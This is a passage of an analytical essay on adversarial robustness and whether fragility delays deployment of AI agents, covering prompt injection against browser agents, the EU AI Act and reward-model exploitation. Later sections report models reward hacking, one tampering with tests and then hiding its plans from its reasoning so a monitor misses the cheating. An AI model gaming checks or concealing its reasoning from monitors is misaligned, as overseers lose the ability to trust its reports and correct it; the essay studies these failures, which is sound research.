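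How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists protection against a real attacker, who has no reason to respect the budget, as one reason to evaluate a defence. Another reason is to measure how far machines still fall short of people, who can still play Pong well on a slightly brighter screen. Korkmaz's results count against the defences for both purposes. They are irrelevant to a researcher who only wants to know which of two training methods works better at 1/255.

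### Does the research add up to progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that another decade of research on adversarial attacks may produce no meaningful progress. They point out that even small perturbations to images remain a largely unsolved problem after a decade of work, although the attacker's goal, the allowed changes and the measure of success are all clear. With language models, these are often unclear. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, the attacker may write any text, and the judge of success is often another language model, which can be wrong or open to attack itself. Developers also update closed models without notice, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

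Prompt injection is the part of their argument closest to agents. An attack's success can be easy to check, for example by seeing whether the agent sent an email. But a realistic test needs a working environment with tools. Most attacks are also written by hand, so developers train mainly against attacks they already know.

One of their premises, that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do, has since weakened. *WMAttack* cites newer systems in which an AI agent finds strong attacks by refining them through trial and error, and OpenAI now trains models against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Better automated attacks should make strong tests easier to run, although a developer's own attacker may miss the same attacks that the developer's defence misses.

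Rando and colleagues also consider the reply that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of average attacks but see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which matters because an attacker can keep trying until something works. But many attempts take more resources and are easier to notice than a few, so a lower average success rate has some value against a persistent attacker.

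For reinforcement learning agents in simulators, the record is better than this general complaint suggests. In Sun and colleagues' tests under PA-AD, PA-ATLA performed best in all four robot tasks, followed by ATLA, the smoothness penalty and ordinary PPO. The size of the gains was much less reliable. In HalfCheetah, ATLA's lead over the smoothness penalty shrank from 1,778 under the earlier attacks to 64 under PA-AD. Sun, Gao and Weng report that, under the strongest attack, their smoothed agents earned on average about twice as much reward as earlier robustly trained agents. For DQN, they used the adapted attacks that had exposed the weakness of smoothing.

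A security field also learns from broken defences. SA-RL exposed the limits of the smoothness penalty and was then used to train agents in ATLA. PA-AD in turn exposed the limits of ATLA and was used for training in PA-ATLA. KataGo's repeated repairs have also removed many specific errors. But the field learns this way only if someone attacks each new defence soon after publication and retests the older ones. That took less than two years for the Ant agents. It took about three for smoothed DQN agents, and until then anyone choosing a defence had only the results of a test that was too easy.

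## Does this fragility slow deployed AI?

Weak tests have slowed research on defences, but companies can sell products while that research is unfinished. For fragility to delay those products, four things have to be true:

1. Trained agents remain open to attack.
2. Developers, customers or regulators insist on robustness for some uses.
3. Nobody can supply that robustness at an acceptable cost.
4. Agents therefore enter those uses later than they otherwise would.

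Even if the first three are true, the delay does not follow automatically, because a product has to meet other requirements too. If engineers work on all of them in parallel, the launch date is

T_launch = max(T_robust, T_other)

where T_robust is the date when the agent becomes robust enough and T_other is the date when it meets every other requirement. Suppose engineers could make a delivery robot robust by 2028 but could not make it cheap enough until 2029. Its fragility would then cost no time at all. Good evidence of a delay would be a product that was ready in every other respect.

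### Who says that fragility causes delay

Papers on robustness often justify their work by saying that fragility limits deployment. Wendl and colleagues, for example, write that the sensitivity of learned policies "limits their use in safety-critical domains". They offer this as a reason to develop certificates, and their experiments measure guaranteed returns, not adoption. In 2017, OpenAI also argued for research by warning that an attacker could use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for another sign. Such statements are weak evidence that fragility delays deployment, because researchers would probably write much the same even if it didn't.

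In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, the research nonprofit Gleave co-founded, treats the abundance of adversarial examples as a reason to expect a later arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most known attacks expose incompetence, which suggests that current systems understand less than their performance implies. On this view, fragility is a symptom of slow progress, not its cause. A program that misjudges rings of stones has a gap in its understanding of Go, and a similar gap in a system that ran a power grid would be a problem even without an attacker. FAR.AI adds that adversarial examples had already been known for about ten years, so forecasters should mostly have allowed for them.

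### Exploitable by whom?

Strong evidence shows that trained agents remain exploitable. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. New attackers have since beaten every retrained Go program that Tseng and colleagues tested, and injected instructions still sometimes work against the newest language models.

Image classifiers have also been hard to defend. Willison (2024) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who recalls that researchers wrote thousands of papers on the subject and still struggled to find effective defences. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference that failed after a one-character change to the attack. The defended model was 92% accurate on normal images but only 5% under the new attack.

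But a weakness doesn't necessarily stop people from using a product. FAR.AI points out that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let an outsider take control. People use these systems anyway, partly because most attackers can't find such a flaw. Machine learning systems are often much easier to exploit, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. Whether a weakness matters to a buyer depends on who could exploit it and what they would gain.

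Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers have a reason to keep their changes imperceptible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped company logos.

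FAR.AI draws the opposite lesson from the work of Gilmer and colleagues. It argues that if attackers can rotate an image, add a conspicuous patch or change the scene, a defence against tiny changes protects even less than it seems to. Both conclusions can be right, because a buyer has little reason to wait for robustness to perturbations of 1/255, and the robustness that would matter in practice is harder to achieve.

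In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized several robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The attack needed no knowledge of the cars' software. The following month, California's regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to expand their paid driverless services in the city.

Prompt injection is different because the simple method is also the effective one. Anyone who can write a product description can attempt it, and an agent with access to a user's email or bank account is worth attacking. If fragility delays any product, it is most likely to delay agents of this kind.

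### Functions that developers have held back

The best example of manipulated inputs delaying a deployment is a browser agent. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Anthropic announced an extension that lets its Claude model operate the Chrome browser. The company gave only 1,000 subscribers access at first and said it wanted to improve the extension's resistance to prompt injection before a wider release. Attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time with the new safeguards in place. Anthropic also blocked the agent from some kinds of website, including financial services.

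The company opened the extension to subscribers on its most expensive plans in November 2025 and to all paying subscribers in December, after a wait of about four months. Companies often start with a small trial, so the attacks may account for only part of the delay. The ban on financial sites is clearer evidence, because it removed a useful function from an otherwise working product.

In December 2025, the consultancy Gartner also recommended that companies block AI browsers for the time being, partly because of prompt injection. The advice shows a demand for security, but not how many companies followed it.

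Some AI deployments are delayed for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, an accident that involved no attack on the car's inputs. Likewise, if a developer shelved a model because it deceived its testers, that would show a safety finding can stop a release, but not that adversarial examples do.

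### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names adversarial examples. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires measures, "where appropriate", against several threats, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

This is much weaker than requiring certificates. The article sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate. The possible measures it lists include detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. It also allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as a backup system. A company might therefore comply while using a fragile network if something else limited the damage.

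The duty does not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

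The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to the slow appointment of national authorities. Standards matter because a developer who follows an official one can presume that a system complies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

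The difficulty of measuring robustness could have contributed to the European Union's postponement of the rule. Article 15 relies on benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage to measure accuracy and robustness, and in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions that standards would need to address. But the regulation does not give this as a reason. The postponement also lets products reach the market sooner, if it affects their timing at all.

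Several exceptions further limit the effect on agents:

- **Existing systems.** A developer can keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Machinery.** The new regulation removes machines, including many robots, from the direct scope of Article 15. The Commission has to write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes, the general health and safety requirements for machines remain fully applicable.
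- **Cars.** The AI Act already left the approval of motor vehicles to separate legislation, so Article 15 does not directly govern robotaxis.
- **Everyday assistants.** A browser agent that shops for its user is generally not a high-risk system, although one that screens job applicants would be.

The exception for existing systems could even speed up some launches, because companies gain by releasing a design before the deadline. It could also discourage improvements. The regulation does not specify whether retraining an agent against a new attack counts as a significant change. If it does, the developer would have to meet all the high-risk requirements to fix one weakness.

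Some lawyers think the requirements will hold products back once they apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement has only delayed the problem. This criticism covers the requirements as a whole, and resistance to adversarial examples is a small part of them.

### What robustness costs

FAR.AI calls the performance that a developer gives up for robustness a "robustness tax", and its figures for image classifiers allow a rough estimate of that loss in years of progress. DensePure, the leading certified method in 2022, correctly labelled 84% of normal images on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Ordinary classifiers had reached 84% four years earlier, and the best of them had since reached 91%. When images could be altered enough to matter but not enough for people to notice,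 DensePure could guarantee correct labels for only 54.6% of them, below the 62% that an ordinary classifier had scored on normal images in 2012.

A customer who insisted on certified robustness in 2022 would therefore have had a classifier about four years behind in accuracy on normal images. This lag is the closest thing to a measured delay, but it would delay deployment only if 84% accuracy were too low for the customer's purpose and the customer refused to buy an uncertified classifier.

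The drawbacks of defenses vary much more for agents. BAR-PPO and the retrained ANYmal controller lost little or none of their normal performance. The extra training time for methods such as ATLA is manageable for a small simulated robot but could be prohibitive for a frontier language model. In Go, no retraining tried so far has given lasting protection.

Companies can also make a system safer without making its policy robust. They can add a second kind of sensor, limit a robot's force, or require a person to approve each payment. These measures have drawbacks too. An agent that asks permission at every step saves its user less time, and launch dates and counts of products on the market don't reflect this kind of loss.

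### Products in use despite known weaknesses

Robotaxis are the most visible evidence against the argument that this fragility slows deployment. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, and Boloor and colleagues misled simulated drivers with painted lines in 2019. Waymo and its regulators did not wait for a general solution before the company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

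Fragility may still have slowed the deployment of robotaxis. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and laser sensors, which measure distance directly and make it harder for one misleading image to cause a crash. If camera-based driving had been more reliable, including under attack, a company might have launched a cheaper car earlier. But the extra sensors also help in rain, darkness and glare, so only part of their cost is for protection against attackers. Companies also reveal little about how much of their driving software was trained by reinforcement learning, so robotaxis are an imperfect test case for the agents studied in research.

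Factory robots are even weaker evidence. Manufacturers install hundreds of thousands of them each year, but most follow programmed movements and have no learned policy to attack. Factories also control who can approach a robot and what its cameras see. Their experience shows that a company can use a fragile controller by keeping attackers away, but we can infer little from it about robots in streets or homes.

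Browser agents offer more direct evidence, because their developers know that the attacks work. OpenAI released a browser with a built-in agent in October 2025 and kept it available after conceding that prompt injection might never be fully solved. This and Anthropic's trial suggest that attacks have delayed some releases by months and limited what the agents may do, but have not kept browser agents off the market.

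### Other obstacles to reinforcement learning

In 2018, very few products used deep reinforcement learning, and adversarial attacks were already known. It would be easy to connect the two. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, gave a long list of other reasons, and deliberate attacks were not among them:

- **Data.** One of the most efficient Atari methods of the time needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to match typical human scores. Most people learn these games in minutes. A simulated robot needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps for a simple task.
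- **Reward design.** A robot arm that earned reward for raising the bottom of a block learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it.
- **Instability.** When Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, with identical settings apart from the random start, three of the runs failed.
- **Overfitting.** Agents that had learned laser tag against one partner played badly against a partner from another training run.
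- **Better alternatives.** Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots, used classical control methods and no reinforcement learning.

Irpan looked for practical uses of reinforcement learning and found two convincing ones, both at Google. One reduced the power consumption of data centres and the other designed neural networks.

Much has changed since then. Irpan had suggested using reinforcement learning only to refine a model already trained another way, and developers of language models now do this routinely. Faster simulators let robots gather training experience more quickly. Developers also vary friction, weight and other conditions during training, so that a policy works better despite differences between the simulator and the real machine. The ANYmal controller learned to walk in simulation and then worked in real tunnels. In 2024, Boston Dynamics added reinforcement learning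 to the walking controller of its commercial robot dog, Spot.

Reinforcement learning thus spread as these obstacles shrank, even though its adversarial weaknesses remained. This is good evidence that fragility was not the main obstacle to the uses that have since been deployed, but it doesn't tell us about uses that have not. For example, an agent that moves money without supervision may already be capable and cheap enough to deploy, in which case its vulnerability to manipulation could be the only remaining obstacle.

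### When one model judges another

FAR.AI is more concerned about an agent exploiting the model used to train it than about an outsider attacking a finished agent. Developers cannot have people judge every answer a language model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a limited number of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

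This in effect makes the language model an attacker. Training pushes it toward whatever scores well, and an answer that exploits an error in the reward model scores as high as a good one. This requires no intent to deceive, and neither does FGSM. FAR.AI notes that reward models used in language-model training can give high scores to gibberish. People can be fooled too. In one robotics experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object without actually grasping it.

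The essay rates how badly this problem affects several methods of training or checking a model. Scalable oversight uses AI assistants to help people judge work that is too hard for them. Iterated amplification starts with a model that imitates people, lets it consult copies of itself, and trains a new model on the results.

| Method | Model's ability to exploit the judge | Model's incentive to do so | Overall risk |
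|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective. Imitation is safer because the model is not rewarded for finding an unusual answer, but imitation does not take the model much beyond human ability. Auditing tools are safer if developers use them only once, at the end. If a model fails and the developers adjust its training until it passes, they may end up selecting a model that fools the audit.

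FAR.AI also estimates when researchers will solve adversarial robustness, which it defines as making systems that nobody can practically exploit to cause a catastrophe. It gives a 20% chance that this happens before transformative AI, 45% afterwards and 35% never. These figures are judgements from 2023, not based on a model. They imply an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives while it is still exploitable. FAR.AI therefore does not expect fragility to hold back the most powerful systems, and worries that developers will build them with safety methods that do not work.

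### How much exploitation training can tolerate

Developers usually limit the problem by penalizing the language model for moving too far from its starting point:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Answers that the original model would almost never write incur a large penalty, even if the reward model scores them highly.

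Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens without enough restraint in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked them with the large one. If the smaller model picks the best of n answers, the true improvement follows approximately

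d·(a − b·d), with d = √KL

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the improvement peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It then declines and disappears at d = 4. A flawed judge is therefore useful up to a point, and a larger judge or one with more training data moves that point further out.

Some safety researchers reply to FAR.AI that if people keep rating the language model's latest answers, they will soon see an exploit and mark it down, and the reward model will learn to recognize it. The reward model therefore only needs to be accurate on answers the current language model is likely to write. Poor robustness then means that training needs more human ratings, though larger models have so far seemed to need fewer.

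Defenders of FAR.AI's argument accept much of this for ordinary tasks. In the worst case, training would move from one exploit to the next and produce a useless model, but probably not a dangerous one. They doubt that the number of ratings will stay manageable, because it could grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task if every exploit requires its own correction. The reply also assumes that people can recognize a bad answer, which will not be true for work that only an AI can check. And a model that has earned reward for deceiving its judge might learn to hide the deception better instead of giving it up.

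Two experiments from 2025 support parts of both positions. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues used a language model to decide whether answers matched a reference solution. During one training run, the model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, which the judge accepted as correct. This is the failure FAR.AI described, but it was easy to notice, and the researchers largely removed it by training a new judge on such empty answers.

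The other result, from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, is harder to dismiss. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A second model monitored its reasoning and usually detected the cheating. When the researchers penalized the reasoning that this monitor flagged, the model at first cheated less. With more training it cheated often again, but its reasoning no longer mentioned its plans, so the monitor missed most cases. More ratings from the same monitor would not have corrected this, because the reasoning no longer contained the evidence.

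Developers have released models trained on human feedback despite these weaknesses. Exploitable judges seem to have made them collect extra ratings and limit training, and to have caused some runs to fail. FAR.AI's suggested remedies would make training more expensive. One is to train a model against the current judge, use human ratings of the result to correct the judge, and then train an earlier copy of the model against the corrected judge. The final model is never rewarded for the exploits found along the way, but the developer pays for the same stretch of training at least twice.

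### Attacks that speed up research

Attacks also help developers find faults early, which could speed up deployment. OpenAI argued in 2017 that adversarial examples give researchers "some traction on AI safety". Most questions about controlling very capable agents were hard to study then because no such agents existed. Adversarial examples were a concrete case of unintended behavior, and anyone could test a proposed solution on an ordinary computer.

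The experiments on robots support this view. Shi and colleagues' learned attacker found ways to make the robot fall that standard tests had missed, and retraining on such attacks also made the real ANYmal steadier on slippery and soft ground. The smoothness penalty was designed as a defence, but it also raised the simulated Humanoid's return when it was not under attack. A developer would want both improvements even without attackers.

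Whether finding a fault speeds up deployment depends on how easily the developer can repair it. ANYmal's developers could retrain the controller in simulation, so the attack quickly led to a better robot. But KataGo's cyclic weakness remains after years of attempted repairs. If a Go program had to be safe against such attacks before release, finding this weakness would have delayed its release.

Fragility may also help the people who oversee AI systems. A tester who can manipulate a model's inputs might get it to reveal something it would otherwise conceal, such as a security breach it has carried out. A fully robust model would resist these tests as well as malicious attacks.
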